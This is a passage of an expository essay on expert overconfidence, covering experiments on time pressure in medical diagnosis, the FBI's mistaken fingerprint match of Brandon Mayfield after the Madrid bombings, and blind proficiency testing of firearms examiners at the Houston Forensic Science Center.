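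Feedback can improve calibration when it teaches a skill, and doctors are fairly well calibrated on at least one question whose answer soon becomes known. It is therefore plausible that missing feedback sustains overconfidence in doctors, but nobody has shown that it produces it. A decisive trial wouldn't be hard to design, because the Utah tool already collects the outcomes and would need only a box for the clinician to enter a probability before the patient moves to the ward.

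## Diagnosis under time pressure

Van der Vegt, Zuccon and colleagues (2020), in *How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making*, cite a survey of consultation times. In 18 countries that together hold about half the world's population, the average visit to a primary care doctor lasts less than five minutes. Many doctors probably reach a diagnosis faster than they would like, and haste may cause some of their mistakes.

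Time pressure makes doctors overconfident only if it reduces their accuracy more than their confidence. Most researchers who have hurried doctors in experiments measured only accuracy, and their results conflict. A few also recorded confidence and found little sign that time pressure makes people surer than they should be.

### How haste could impair judgement

Psychologists often divide thinking into two kinds. One is fast and automatic, as when an experienced doctor recognises shingles at a glance. The other is slow and deliberate, and can catch the first kind's errors. This checking takes effort, and a doctor in a hurry could have no time for it. Watching the clock may also be the kind of distraction that Kahneman and Klein thought weakens self-monitoring. In *Time pressure in diagnosing written clinical cases* (Hooftman, Olson and colleagues, 2025), a time bar appeared above each case,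 and some of the residents taking part said it distracted them or made it hard to focus.

Haste could also lead a doctor to consider fewer explanations. If she has ten minutes with a patient who is short of breath, she may think of pneumonia, heart failure and a clot in the lung, and has to divide her belief among the three. If she has two minutes, she may think only of pneumonia and have no alternative to weigh against it. *The effect of clinical experience, judgment task difficulty and time pressure* (Yang, Thompson and Bland, 2012) connects this with the need for closure, a desire for a definite answer that grows when people must decide at once. People in that state consider fewer hypotheses and become more confident in the one they favour. Haste would then lower accuracy while raising confidence.

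But haste might also lower confidence. Aiyer and colleagues note that confidence depends partly on how long a person has deliberated, even though longer deliberation doesn't always improve the decision. A doctor who knows she rushed may trust her answer less.

### Telling doctors that they are behind schedule

Researchers led by Dalal ALQahtani ran three experiments in which senior residents in internal medicine each diagnosed eight written cases, with some residents under time pressure. To create the pressure without a real deadline, the computer told these residents after each case that they were behind schedule. *Failure to demonstrate effects of interruptions on diagnostic reasoning* (Alajaji, Saleh and colleagues, 2022) later used the same method and describes the display. A green bar showed the cases remaining and a red bar showed the time left, with comments such as "Fast, but you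 are still behind schedule." The bars did not depend on the resident's actual speed.

In the smallest experiment, *The Influence of Time Pressure and Case Complexity on Physicians' Diagnostic Performance*, ALQahtani, Rotgans and colleagues (2016) tested 37 residents and found no difference in accuracy between the two groups. But the messages meant to hurry residents didn't work, and both groups spent nearly the same time on each case, so the experiment provides little evidence about how haste affects accuracy.

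*Does time pressure have a negative effect on diagnostic accuracy?* (Alqahtani, Rotgans and colleagues, 2016) tested 42 residents. Those who received the messages spent an average of 96 seconds on a case, against 152 in the other group. Their accuracy score was 0.33 against 0.51, or about 37% more errors. When the researchers reanalyzed the data, they found that pressure reduced accuracy only when the cases were not too difficult and the residents had an intermediate level of expertise. This makes sense, since extra time can't help someone who would never have found the answer, but the pattern was found after the fact in a small group.

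The third experiment, reported in *Factors underlying suboptimal diagnostic performance in physicians under time pressure* (Alqahtani, Rotgans and colleagues, 2018), tested why time pressure lowers accuracy. Among 75 residents, those under pressure again did worse, scoring 0.44 against 0.53. They also reported more stress (5.80 against 4.69) and fewer plausible alternative diagnoses (0.37 against 0.51). The researchers concluded that pressure lowers accuracy by raising stress and reducing the number of hypotheses. Their analysis supports only half of that explanation. Time pressure had statistically significant links to stress and to fewer hypotheses, but neither of these was significantly linked to wrong answers.

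Hooftman and colleagues found that a shorter time limit did not reduce the number of possible diagnoses doctors listed. Their 42 American residents listed an average of 2.50 with a short limit and 2.48 with a long one. But the limit applied only to reading the case. The residents could take as long as they liked to type their lists, and some may have thought of the alternatives only while typing.

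### Experiments in which speed did no harm

Another group doubted that slowing down would help. Norman, Sherbino and colleagues (2014), in *The etiology of diagnostic errors*, asked 204 second-year residents to diagnose 20 cases on a computer. They told some to be as quick as possible without making mistakes, and others to be careful, thorough and reflective. The quick group got 44.5% right and the careful group 45.0%. The researchers did not assign residents at random, since the quick group took part in 2010 and the careful group in 2011.

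Monteiro, Sherbino and colleagues (2015), in *Disrupting diagnostic reasoning*, randomly assigned 152 residents and 46 emergency physicians to a fast or a slow group. Monteiro's doctoral thesis, *The influence of task demands and experience on diagnostic accuracy* (2013), gives the details. The fast group had about 30 minutes for 20 cases, with a timer on the screen, and had to imagine a busy emergency department with a backlog of patients. The slow group had 45 minutes and instructions to consider all the data. Residents got 43% right in both groups, while emergency physicians got 70% in the fast group and 71% in the slow one. The experiment was large enough to detect a difference of about four percentage points.

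The fast group had 30 minutes for 20 cases, or 90 seconds a case, but used only 55 seconds. Interruptions that the researchers built into half the cases took up some of the remaining time, but most participants still had time to spare. The time pressure was therefore mild, which may partly explain why the results conflict with those of the Alqahtani experiments.

| Experiment | Average time per case, unhurried and hurried | Time lost | Accuracy, unhurried and hurried |
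|---|---|---|---|
| Alqahtani and colleagues, 75 residents | 182 and 86 seconds | 53% | 0.53 and 0.44 |
| Alqahtani and colleagues, 42 residents | 152 and 96 seconds | 37% | 0.51 and 0.33 |
| Monteiro and colleagues, 198 doctors | 73 and 55 seconds | 25% | No significant difference |
| Norman and colleagues, 204 residents | 89 and 69 seconds | 22% | 0.450 and 0.445 |
| ALQahtani and colleagues, 37 residents | Nearly the same | About none | No significant difference |

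Accuracy fell in the two experiments where doctors lost more than a third of their time, and held steady in the other three. Five experiments with different cases can't establish a threshold, and the experiment with the largest loss of time didn't have the largest drop in accuracy. But the pattern is consistent with the idea that doctors can lose some time without becoming less accurate, and make more mistakes if they lose more than that.

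Doctors who have much less time may be only moderately less accurate. In one experiment by Alajaji and colleagues, internal medicine residents spent about ten minutes on each of eleven cases, and their scores imply that at least 47% of their diagnoses were wholly or partly right. In another, emergency medicine residents saw the same cases with the false progress bars, spent 90 seconds on each, and were wholly or partly right 40% of the time. This comparison is rough because the two groups came from different specialties.

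The progress bars both shorten the time doctors take and make them feel hurried, and either effect could lower accuracy. Hooftman and colleagues separated the two by telling residents either that they would have enough time or that time was restricted, and independently setting a long or short limit. Accuracy was 47% under the long limit and 39% under the short one. The warning made residents feel more pressed but had no significant effect on accuracy. The screen moved on automatically in 28% of cases under the short limit, compared with 8% under the long one. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come from residents not finishing reading the case, rather than failing to check their thinking.

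In the most recent of these experiments, the wording of a case had a clearer effect than time pressure. Monick and Zhang (2025), in *Cognitive Frame and Time Pressure as Moderators Of Clinical Reasoning*, gave 39 emergency physicians at Jefferson Health in Philadelphia a case that suggested a clot in the lung. One version opened with recent surgery and used textbook terms such as "hemoptysis". The other scattered the same facts and used plainer words, such as "blood-tinged sputum". Some physicians had 62 seconds to read the case, with a countdown on the screen. The wording affected whether physicians listed a clot among their top three diagnoses (*P* = .01), while the effect of the time limit was not statistically significant (*P* = .09).

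The sample was small, so that second result is weak evidence that time doesn't matter. Among the 32 physicians who listed a clot, those with the countdown were more likely to put it first, though the estimate is very imprecise. This fits the idea that hurried people commit to a leading explanation. In this case that explanation was the intended one, so committing to it did no harm.

Time seems to matter more when a doctor has to look something up. Van der Vegt and colleagues asked 109 people, mostly final-year medical students, to answer 16 clinical questions from their own knowledge and then again with a search engine for medical papers, allowing three, six or nine minutes per question. With the search engine, participants got 65% right when they felt little time pressure and 41% when they felt a lot. But they rated the pressure themselves after each question. Someone whose search fails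 is likely to say there wasn't enough time, so failure may have caused some of the reported pressure. Accuracy also differed a little before anyone searched, with 36% right on the low-pressure questions and 31% on the high-pressure ones.

Evidence from real hospitals is scarce. Hooftman and colleagues describe a 2008 study by Welker and colleagues of hospitals that shortened their quality target for giving pneumonia patients a first antibiotic from eight hours to four. Diagnoses of pneumonia became less accurate, although the average time to the first dose hardly changed and was already far below four hours. Doctors may have been responding more to the publicly reported target than to time pressure, by diagnosing doubtful cases as pneumonia so that treatment could start. A doctor who does that may know that the diagnosis is uncertain.

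### Fast and right

Quick diagnoses are often the correct ones. Staal, Alsma and colleagues (2021), in *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, timed 117 residents in internal medicine without hurrying them. Correct diagnoses took an average of 115 seconds and incorrect ones 129. The researchers compared each resident's correct diagnoses with the same resident's incorrect ones, so the difference isn't merely because better doctors are faster. It is probably because people solve easy cases quickly and take longer over hard ones. The study doesn't show what would happen if residents had half as much time for the hard cases.

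Experience can also make people faster and more accurate. In a study by Monteiro and colleagues, emergency physicians averaged 54 seconds a case and got 71% right, while residents averaged 65 seconds and got 43% right.

Klein's fire commanders are the best-known counterexample to the idea that haste ruins judgement by limiting how many alternatives people consider. They usually decided well after considering a single option, because years of fighting fires, in a setting with valid cues and clear feedback, had taught them which option to think of first.

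In *Sources of Power* (1998), Klein tells of a lieutenant whose crew was spraying water on what seemed to be a kitchen fire. The living room was hotter and quieter than it should have been, and he ordered everyone out without knowing what was wrong. The floor then collapsed, because the main fire was in the basement. His doubt came as quickly as a first impression. If the story is typical, a well-trained person can notice that a judgement is wrong without stopping to deliberate, even under time pressure. But Klein relied largely on commanders' recollections, and he did not measure how often they were right or how sure they had been.

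### What happens to confidence

Hooftman and colleagues come closest to testing whether haste makes doctors overconfident, because they recorded both accuracy and confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. The last row of the table below shows the difference between the two.

| | Long time limit | Short time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 47.2% | 39.4% |
| Average confidence | 58.4 | 52.8 |
| Overconfidence, in points | 11.2 | 13.4 |

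The residents were overconfident under both time limits. With less time, their accuracy fell by about eight points and their confidence by about six, so their overconfidence grew by only two. With about 160 diagnoses under each limit, chance could shift that two-point increase by ten points either way. The experiment therefore can't rule out a moderate effect on calibration, but the residents were clearly less confident when they had less time.

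The residents rated their confidence only after finishing all the cases, when the clock had stopped. They may have felt surer when they made each diagnosis and had second thoughts later. This limits what we can learn from the result, because doctors in a clinic act on the confidence they have at the time.

Yang and colleagues had 34 experienced nurses and 63 student nurses look at 25 simulated patients, with vital signs on a monitor, and judge whether each was at risk of a crisis such as a cardiac arrest. After each judgement, the participants said how confident they were. They had 20 seconds for each of the first 12 patients and no time limit for the rest. Time pressure had no overall effect on accuracy or confidence, and little effect on calibration.

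Under time pressure, however, the nurses were more confident on the easy cases and less confident on the difficult ones. The need for closure would explain the rise in confidence but not the fall. Since the nurses were generally underconfident on easy cases and overconfident on difficult ones, both changes brought their confidence closer to their accuracy. But time pressure may not have caused this improvement. The hurried cases always came first and involved different patients, so the nurses' growing familiarity with the task, or the choice of patients, could have produced it.

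In the literature-search experiment, confidence was also lower under high time pressure, for right answers as well as wrong ones. This suggests a general loss of confidence rather than better judgment about which answers to doubt. Van der Vegt and colleagues measured confidence on a five-point scale from "no confidence" to "certain", so their ratings can't be used to tell whether confidence fell as much as accuracy. *Should Intelligence Tests Be Speeded or Unspeeded?* (2023) reports that accuracy and confidence were also lower under time pressure outside medicine, on a test of abstract reasoning. Participants with ten minutes were less accurate and less confident than those with unlimited time, and the two differences were similar in size relative to the usual spread of scores.

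So far, time pressure explains some of doctors' mistakes better than it explains their confidence in them. But most of these experiments made the pressure obvious with a countdown, a coloured bar or a warning, which gave doctors a reason to doubt their answers. Doctors who are rushed every day may stop noticing the pressure. *Tracing the decision-making process of physicians with a Decision Process Matrix* (2016) followed residents' reasoning through 55 cases, and the residents reported feeling time pressure in only 11 of them. Their confidence was about the same in those cases (8.6) as in the others (8.5). Eleven cases are too few to support a conclusion, and residents who didn't feel hurried may simply have had enough time.

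## The FBI's fingerprint error in the Madrid bombing case

Fingerprint examiners rarely find out whether the matches they declare are right. An exception followed the 2004 Madrid train bombings, when four experienced examiners matched a print to an American lawyer, Brandon Mayfield, but Spanish police found that another man had left it. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General could therefore compare the examiners' work with the correct answer, feature by feature, in *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006).

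### From the database search to the release

On March 11, 2004, terrorists bombed several commuter trains in Madrid and killed about 200 people. Spanish police found a stolen van near one of the stations. It contained a blue plastic bag that held detonators and had fingerprints on it. The police circulated images of the prints through Interpol, and the FBI Laboratory received them on Saturday, March 13.

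Terry Green, a supervisor in the laboratory's fingerprint units, marked seven features on print number 17. He then searched FBI databases, which held the prints of more than 47 million people. The computer returned up to 20 candidates from each database. On March 16 Green decided that the fourth-ranked candidate from the criminal file had left the print, and he stopped comparing the print with the others on that list. He looked up the candidate's name, Mayfield, only after making this decision. Mayfield's prints were on file because police had arrested him as a teenager, on a charge that a court later dismissed.

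The laboratory required a second examiner to verify every match. Michael Wieners, a unit chief, chose John Massey, a retired FBI examiner with 35 years' experience who worked on contract. Massey waited for Mayfield's original inked cards and confirmed the match on March 19. Wieners agreed, though he had not yet done a full examination himself. The upper left part of the Madrid print contained details that appeared nowhere in Mayfield's prints. Green attributed them to a separate touch, and Wieners accepted this, though he later told the Inspector General that the area had given him "heartburn from the get-go".

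The FBI put Mayfield under 24-hour surveillance and secretly searched his home and office. Agents learned that he was a Muslim and had represented a convicted terrorist in a child custody dispute. They found nothing that tied him to the bombing and no record of recent foreign travel.

On April 13 the Spanish police reported that their own comparison was "negativo". Two days later the laboratory told the FBI's counterterrorism division that it was "absolutely confident" of the match. Wieners flew to Madrid and explained the match to about ten Spanish officials, who agreed only to look at the prints again.

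The FBI planned to approach Mayfield in late May or June. But on May 4 a reporter asked about an American whose print had turned up in the case, and officials feared Mayfield would flee if the story came out. On May 6 agents arrested him as a material witness, a person a court can detain to secure testimony. His lawyers chose an outside expert, Kenneth Moses, from three names the FBI Laboratory had recommended, and the judge appointed him. On May 19 Moses testified that the print was Mayfield's.

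The same day, the Spanish police told the FBI that the print belonged to Ouhnane Daoud, an Algerian. The judge released Mayfield on May 20, after 14 days in custody. The Los Angeles Times (2006) reported that he had spent up to 22 hours a day in solitary confinement. The FBI withdrew the match on May 24 and apologised.

### How details moved from one print to the other

A latent print is a fingerprint that someone leaves by accident, and it is often small, smudged or distorted. An examiner compares it with a known print, which police usually take under controlled conditions. The overall pattern, such as a loop or an arch, can rule a person out but can't identify anyone, because many people share it. Examiners identify people mostly by the places where a ridge ends or splits in two, which they call points. Some also use much smaller details, such as pores and the shapes of ridge edges, though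 others doubt that latent prints reproduce these reliably.

The FBI's method has four steps. The examiner analyses the latent print alone, compares it with the known print, evaluates whether the two agree well enough to call a match, and passes any match to a colleague for verification. Analysis comes first because someone who has just seen a clear ridge ending in the known print may think they see the same feature in a blurred patch of the latent one.

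This is visible in Green's work because his computer search recorded how he read print 17 before he saw Mayfield's. After the comparison, he changed his reading of five of the seven points he had marked. He changed three splits to ridge endings and one ending to a split, and he moved one point down a ridge. Every change brought his reading closer to Mayfield's print. The Inspector General checked the points against Daoud's finger and found that four of Green's five original readings were correct.

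Green eventually charted 15 points of agreement. Five of them don't exist on Daoud's finger. The other ten do, but Green correctly identified whether the ridge ended or split at only three of them. He and Wieners also relied on tiny details, none of which matched anything in Daoud's prints. Wieners had found one pair of dots very persuasive. The dots appeared in one of Mayfield's known prints, but not in another print of the same finger taken the same day.

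The Inspector General calls this circular reasoning. A point of agreement is evidence only if it could have failed to agree. Suppose that a point on the wrong person's finger would agree by chance one time in five, and that a point on the right person's finger would always agree. Each independent point of agreement then multiplies the odds that the prints came from the same person by five. If the examiner sees five further points in the latent print only because they are in the known print, those points would seem to agree no matter who left the latent print, so they add no evidence. An examiner who counts them will overestimate the strength of the evidence by a factor of 5⁵, or 3,125.

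Examiners often revise their first reading, and doing so isn't always a mistake. In a 2015 study by Bradford Ulery and colleagues, 170 examiners marked the features they saw, both before and after they were shown a known print. They added or removed at least one point in 90% of the matches they declared, and nearly all of those matches were correct. In the single false match, the examiner had added almost all of the agreeing points after seeing the known print.

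Green found the ten real points because Mayfield's finger and Daoud's had ridge features in similar places, separated by similar numbers of ridges. Previously reported lookalike prints had shared no more than eight or nine such points. The Inspector General considered the resemblance extremely unusual and a major cause of the error.

A database search makes such a resemblance much easier to find. Suppose, for illustration, that a stranger's finger has a one in 100 million chance of resembling a latent print this closely. Comparing the print with the ten fingers of one innocent suspect then carries a risk of one in ten million. Searching the FBI's 470 million prints would turn up four or five lookalikes, and the computer would put them near the top of its list. Ken Smith, a postal inspection examiner, said he had encountered 25 to 30 false identifications in 14 years on a certification board,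 all but one involving a candidate from a computer search. A rule of thumb that works when detectives have found the suspect by other means can fail when a computer chose the suspect for the resemblance.

The examiners also had to explain away the differences, because under the laboratory's rules a single unexplained difference ruled out a match. Green and Wieners attributed the upper left area to a separate touch and the differing distances between points to slipping or twisting. The Inspector General found such explanations individually plausible but thought that together they required too many coincidences. FBI procedures didn't require examiners to record differences, so the only evidence of how Green and Wieners had dealt with them in March was what they remembered after learning of the error.

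### Why four opinions were worth little more than one

Four examiners had declared or endorsed the match by the time Moses testified, but their agreement was not strong confirmation because their errors were not independent. Suppose one search in 1,000 turns up a lookalike print that each examiner has a 50% chance of mistaking for a match, and that examiners make no other errors. A single examiner is then wrong once in 2,000 searches. If errors were independent, four examiners would all be wrong about the same search once in 16 trillion. In this example they are all wrong once in 16,000, because a print that misled the first examiner is just as likely to mislead each of the others.

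That calculation assumes that the examiners work without knowing one another's answers. In the Mayfield case each later examiner knew that a colleague had already found a match. Wieners admitted that his high regard for Green and Massey had biased his review. Moses knew the FBI's answer too, since he later described the moment when his mind "shifted toward agreement with the Bureau's identification".

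In June 2004, the FBI asked an international panel of seven fingerprint experts to review the error. The panel concluded that knowledge of Green's conclusion had "tainted" the later examinations. According to the Los Angeles Times article *FBI Analysts Faulted in Arrest of Portland Lawyer*, the panel found that two colleagues were afraid to contradict a supervisor. Fear seems unlikely, since Wieners was a unit chief and Massey did not depend on Green for assignments or promotion.

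The Inspector General was more cautious than the panel and did not find enough evidence that the verification procedure had caused the error. Massey declined to be interviewed and left no notes, but colleagues doubted that he would defer to anyone. The Inspector General also pointed out that Moses had reached the same conclusion outside the laboratory, so pressure from FBI colleagues was not necessary for the mistake. But Moses also knew the earlier answer, so his case doesn't show that knowing it was harmless.

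The laboratory's procedures also tended to hide disagreement. Two other FBI examiners looked at the prints informally in March and noticed differences. Both said they lacked the time to finish, and one thought he might have mentioned his concerns to Green in passing. Neither opinion entered the file. Even when an official verifier refused to confirm a match, a supervisor could appoint another one. The Inspector General found no rule requiring anyone to record the refusal, so a file could show complete agreement after an examiner had disagreed.

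### Experiments on what examiners are told

In 2006 the psychologist Itiel Dror, with David Charlton and Ailsa Péron, used the case's notoriety to test how much an earlier answer changes what an examiner sees, which the case alone can't show. They gave each of five fingerprint experts, who had an average of 17 years' experience, a pair of prints that the expert had declared a match in ordinary casework about five years earlier. The researchers falsely said it was the pair the FBI had wrongly matched in the Madrid case, then asked the experts to disregard this and judge the prints themselves.

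Only one expert still called the pair a match. Three said the prints came from different people, and one said there was too little information to decide.

Five experts is a small sample, and no comparison group re-examined old matches without the misleading story, so some of the experts might have changed their minds anyway. The suggestion was also much stronger than most that examiners encounter. Dror and Charlton then ran a better-controlled experiment, in which six experts each re-examined eight pairs from their own past cases. Half of the 48 pairs came with a story, such as that the suspect had confessed or had been in custody at the time of the crime. The experts reversed or withdrew four of their 24 earlier conclusions when there was a story and two of 24 when there wasn't, a difference that chance could easily produce. The two changes without a story show that experts sometimes contradict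 their own earlier conclusions even without such a prompt.

Later studies had mixed results. In 2009 Glenn Langenburg, Christophe Champod and Pat Wertheim gave experts biasing information as they verified comparisons. This made the experts more cautious, and they reached fewer definite conclusions and fewer wrong ones than a control group. Novices, however, tended to follow the biasing information and make errors. A 2019 review of several forensic disciplines by Glinda Cooper and Vanessa Meterko found four studies of examiners who knew a previous decision, and all four reported that this knowledge had an effect. The research supports keeping earlier answers from verifiers, but it doesn't justify assuming that four in every five experts would reverse themselves.

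The Spanish examiners also knew the FBI's answer, but they rejected it. That may have been easier for them because, before seeing Mayfield's prints, the Spanish police were already surprised that an American would be involved. Their other suspects were local Moroccans.

### A contrary answer that changed little

Before 2004, FBI examiners had little reason to think they made mistakes. Stephen Meagher, another unit chief, testified in 2002 that the FBI made a false identification about once every 11 years. He based this estimate on conversations with colleagues, and the Inspector General did not check it. The estimate could include only errors that someone had discovered, such as one that an examiner noticed in 1999 while preparing for a trial, after her verifier had missed it.

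Few other errors were likely to come to light. Wieners had become a unit chief in 2001, and although his unit had since made thousands of identifications, he had never had to settle a dispute between an examiner and a verifier. A conviction would be weak evidence that a match was correct if the match had helped persuade the jury. The laboratory tested every examiner annually and required a perfect score. Passing could make examiners more confident, but it did not show how they would do on a print as poor as number 17.

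Massey had received more correction than most. He had made three false identifications between 1969 and 1974, in an earlier FBI job comparing inked prints at high speed. Wieners, who had done the same work, called errors in it "very commonplace". The laboratory had no record of any error by Massey in his decades as a latent print examiner, perhaps because he was much better at that job or because his mistakes in it were harder to discover.

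A lack of feedback can help explain why the examiners trusted the match in March, but it can't explain why they still trusted it in April, after another national laboratory had contradicted it. Green and Wieners re-examined the prints. Wieners searched all ten of Mayfield's fingers for the details in the upper left area, failed to find them, and again concluded that the area came from a separate touch. Neither asked for the reasons behind the Spanish result before the FBI laboratory reaffirmed its own. The Inspector General thought the FBI laboratory should have found out those reasons and given the prints to an examiner who had not yet taken a position.

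In the FBI laboratory's defence, the Spanish report was an opinion rather than ground truth. Its wording was ambiguous, because Spanish examiners used "negative" both for prints that didn't match and for comparisons they couldn't settle. The head of the Spanish laboratory also called the finding preliminary.

Daoud's prints were much harder to dismiss, but even they did not persuade everyone. Wieners said his "heart sank" when he saw that Daoud's finger had the missing details. He soon believed the Spanish were right, but kept this to himself because he no longer trusted his own objectivity. Two other examiners suggested that Mayfield and Daoud had each left part of the print. Green still thought it was Mayfield's, and later told the Inspector General that nothing in the laboratory's overnight re-examination of May 23 had convinced him he had made a mistake.

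By April the examiners also knew about Mayfield's religion and his terrorist client, neither of which they had known about when they made the match. Wieners acknowledged that they might have been more sceptical if the suspect had been someone like the "Maytag Repairman", a harmless character in American advertisements. The Inspector General concluded that this information probably contributed to the examiners' failure to reconsider the match. The reasoning was circular, because the FBI had investigated Mayfield only because of the fingerprint, and what it learned about him then made the fingerprint seem more credible.

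### Whether urgency mattered

The international panel and the Inspector General disagreed about the pressure of the case and about the role of the computer search.

| Possible cause | International panel | Inspector General |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure of a high-profile case | It influenced Green's first judgement | Not enough evidence that it caused the error |
| Faith in the computer search | The power of the computer match led Green to expect a match | The examiners knew that most searches fail, and the resemblance misled them |

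The panel met for two days, interviewed three FBI employees and could not take the fingerprint images away. The Inspector General had far more time, witnesses and material, so its conclusions deserve more weight. It also had a good argument against blaming the error on pressure, because Green had searched for matches to at least seven other prints from the same attack, under the same urgency, without declaring one.

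The timetable also does not suggest that the examiners lacked time. Green reached his conclusion on the third day after the images arrived, and Massey waited for better copies of Mayfield's prints. The clearest sign of a shortage of time is that the two informal reviewers noticed problems but did not finish their reviews.

The Inspector General's consultants thought that fear of letting a terrorist go could also push an examiner towards a match in a close case. In 2008 Hall and Player tested whether the seriousness of a crime affected the decisions of 70 fingerprint experts at London's Metropolitan Police. They gave everyone the same ambiguous print, with a report of either a forgery or a murder. The murder report did not significantly change the experts' decisions, although about half of those who read it felt that it had affected them. However, the experts knew that they were in an experiment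 and that a mistake would not let a murderer go free.

Time pressure had a clearer effect later. The press inquiry brought forward the arrest while the Spanish were still re-examining the print. On the night of May 23, four FBI examiners worked until morning because their superiors wanted an answer for a briefing of the FBI's director. They declared the print of "no value" for identification. Within about three weeks, Meagher had identified it as Daoud's. In this instance, time pressure seems to have given the examiners too little confidence in the evidence.

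### A laboratory that reported only certainty

The Inspector General concluded that the laboratory failed to catch its error mainly because the two men's prints were so similar and because the laboratory was overconfident that its examiners were better than others. The finding of overconfidence rests mainly on the laboratory's response to Spain. After the Madrid meeting, Wieners told a prosecutor, according to her notes, that the Spanish examiners' neglect of the tiniest details reflected less expertise. He later said those same details had "betrayed" the FBI.

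The laboratory's reporting rules also did not let examiners report moderate confidence in a match. An examiner could report an identification, which meant complete certainty, an exclusion, or an inconclusive comparison. Professional standards prohibited "probable" matches. In practice, some FBI examiners who could not decide whether a latent print matched a good-quality known print went back and declared the latent print to be of no value. Investigators then never learned that the laboratory could neither identify nor rule out a suspect.

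Green's certainty was useful to investigators. An FBI agent told the court in an affidavit that Green considered the match a "100% identification", wording Green had approved. The agent also suggested that Mayfield might have travelled on false documents. The Inspector General found that the draft where this claim first appeared contained no evidence for it except the fingerprint. The judge later treated the print as a powerful reason to think that Mayfield would flee. A more tentative report might not have been enough to hold him.

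But the case doesn't show that such rewards made the examiners overconfident. Green was proud of the match and showed it to a colleague, which suggests that he believed it. It is less clear what Wieners believed. The laboratory said it was absolutely confident, yet he had "heartburn" about the upper left area, though he said that Green's explanation had satisfied him. He may have talked himself out of a justified doubt, or still felt some of it while the laboratory reported none.

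Since the laboratory stated every match as a certainty, its overconfidence equalled the share of its matches that were wrong. If that share was one in 1,000, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was a tenth of a percentage point, far smaller than the gaps found among doctors. One famous error isn't enough to estimate that share. The laboratory also failed to vary its stated confidence with the quality of the evidence. Meagher rated the clarity of print 17 at two or three out of ten, but the laboratory had reported the match with the same certainty as it would for a perfect print.

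## Hidden test cases in a Houston crime laboratory

A pilot who makes a navigation error soon learns of it because the plane fails to reach its destination, but a fingerprint examiner who makes an error usually hears nothing. The National Commission on Forensic Science's *Optimizing Human Performance in Crime Laboratories through Testing and Feedback* (2016) uses this contrast to explain why examiners struggle to improve. The Commission, which advised the US Justice Department, saw testing examiners on samples whose true origin someone else already knows as the only consistently reliable remedy. Such tests could also be used to estimate how often confident examiners are wrong, which the Mayfield error could not.

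### Why ordinary tests teach examiners little

Accredited laboratories already test their examiners, usually with kits from a commercial supplier. Examiners know the kit is a test and nearly always pass. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* (Scurich and Albright, 2026) puts the usual error rate on firearms tests from Collaborative Testing Services, a major supplier, at 1% or less. The company's president told the Commission that he had been under commercial pressure to make the tests easier.

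The Commission compared these kits to a driving test, which identifies people who can't drive but doesn't show when an icy mountain road is too dangerous. Examiners need to learn which smudged prints or battered bullets are too difficult for them, and they can't learn that from easy samples. In *How do latent print examiners perceive proficiency testing?*, Kelley, Gardner and colleagues (2020) found that the test items most like real casework were also the hardest and had the poorest prints.

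People may also work differently when they know someone is checking. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) cites a 1977 study that sent laboratories both announced and disguised samples. The laboratories made more errors on the disguised ones, including both false negatives and false positives.

Large research studies use harder material than the kits, but they rely on volunteers, and the examiners who most need correcting may never sign up. Monson, Smith and Peters (2023) reply in *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners* that nobody has shown that volunteers perform better than their colleagues. They also report that some of their volunteers dropped out before examining anything because they realised how much work the study involved.

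### How the laboratory disguises a test

The Houston Forensic Science Center serves the city's police but operates independently of them. In September 2015 it began slipping mock cases into its ordinary work, starting with toxicology and adding firearms that December. In this practice, called blind proficiency testing, the examiner receives a case with a known answer and has no reason to think it is a test.

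To create a firearms test case, staff fire guns that the police were about to destroy, or guns of their own. If they use more than one gun, they usually mark the bullets and cartridge cases in ultraviolet ink to track which gun each came from. The quality division, which is separate from the examiners, invents a subject with an online name generator, picks a Houston street address and obtains a police incident number. Its staff package the evidence as the police would, leave it in the police property room and request the analysis in the name of a real officer who has agreed. They also warn the officer that an examiner may call with questions.

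Examiners know that some of their cases are mock ones. They receive a Starbucks gift card for spotting one and pay a dollar for a false alarm. By the end of 2018 they had recognised 51 of 901 completed tests across all departments, including 3 of 25 firearms cases. Overly neat handwriting on early forms revealed that the cases were mock ones, so the staff began writing with their other hand. One firearms examiner correctly suspected a test because the gun "smelled familiar", although she had never examined it before.

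### No false matches and many inconclusive answers

A gun leaves marks on the bullets and cartridge cases it fires. Some of these, called class characteristics, come from features shared by every gun of that design, such as the number of grooves in the barrel. Finer marks come from manufacturing and wear and may be particular to one gun. An examiner compares two items under a microscope and reports an identification (the same gun), an elimination (different guns) or an inconclusive result.

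*Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports 51 mock cases from December 2015 to June 2021, in which 11 examiners made 570 determinations. The researchers excluded 12 because they could no longer establish the true answer.

| True answer | Examiners correct | Inconclusive | Examiners wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same gun | 267 | 119 (31%) | 0 | 386 |
| Different guns | 37 | 106 (74%) | 0 | 143 |
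| Item unfit for comparison | 29 | 0 | 0 | 29 |
| All | 333 | 225 (40.3%) | 0 | 558 |

The examiners never matched items from different guns and never ruled out a true match. The laboratory judged none of the results unsatisfactory, but it counted an inconclusive answer as satisfactory if its firearms manager considered it technically sound. Excluding the 29 items that were unfit for comparison raises the share of inconclusive answers from 40.3% to 42.5%.

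Examiners had the most difficulty with bullets. They called 62% of bullet comparisons inconclusive, against 22% for cartridge cases, probably because only the barrel marks a bullet, while several parts of the gun mark a cartridge case. They ruled out a common source for just 13 of the 72 pairs of bullets from different guns, always on class characteristics rather than finer marks.

Zero errors is encouraging, but the sample is small. When something never happens in *n* independent trials, its true rate could plausibly be as high as about 3/*n*. With 143 pairs from different guns, the rate of false matches could be up to about 2%. The examiners gave a definite answer on only 37 of those pairs, so up to about 8% of definite answers on such pairs could be wrong. These limits are too low, because the same bullet often appeared in several comparisons, so the comparisons were not independent.

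The answers also came from pairs of examiners, because a colleague checks every comparison. The checker normally sees the first answer, as the FBI's verifiers did in the Mayfield case. The laboratory hides the first answer in about one firearms case a month, and Hundl and colleagues report that the two examiners initially disagreed in 8 of 40 such cases. After the laboratory adopted a formal policy for handling disagreements in 2018, it documented only one about a comparison in the mock cases, where the checker could usually see the first answer. Managers chose which cases to check blind, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. But Scurich and Albright describe a European study of real firearms cases in which the odds of disagreement were five times higher when the checker did not know the first answer.

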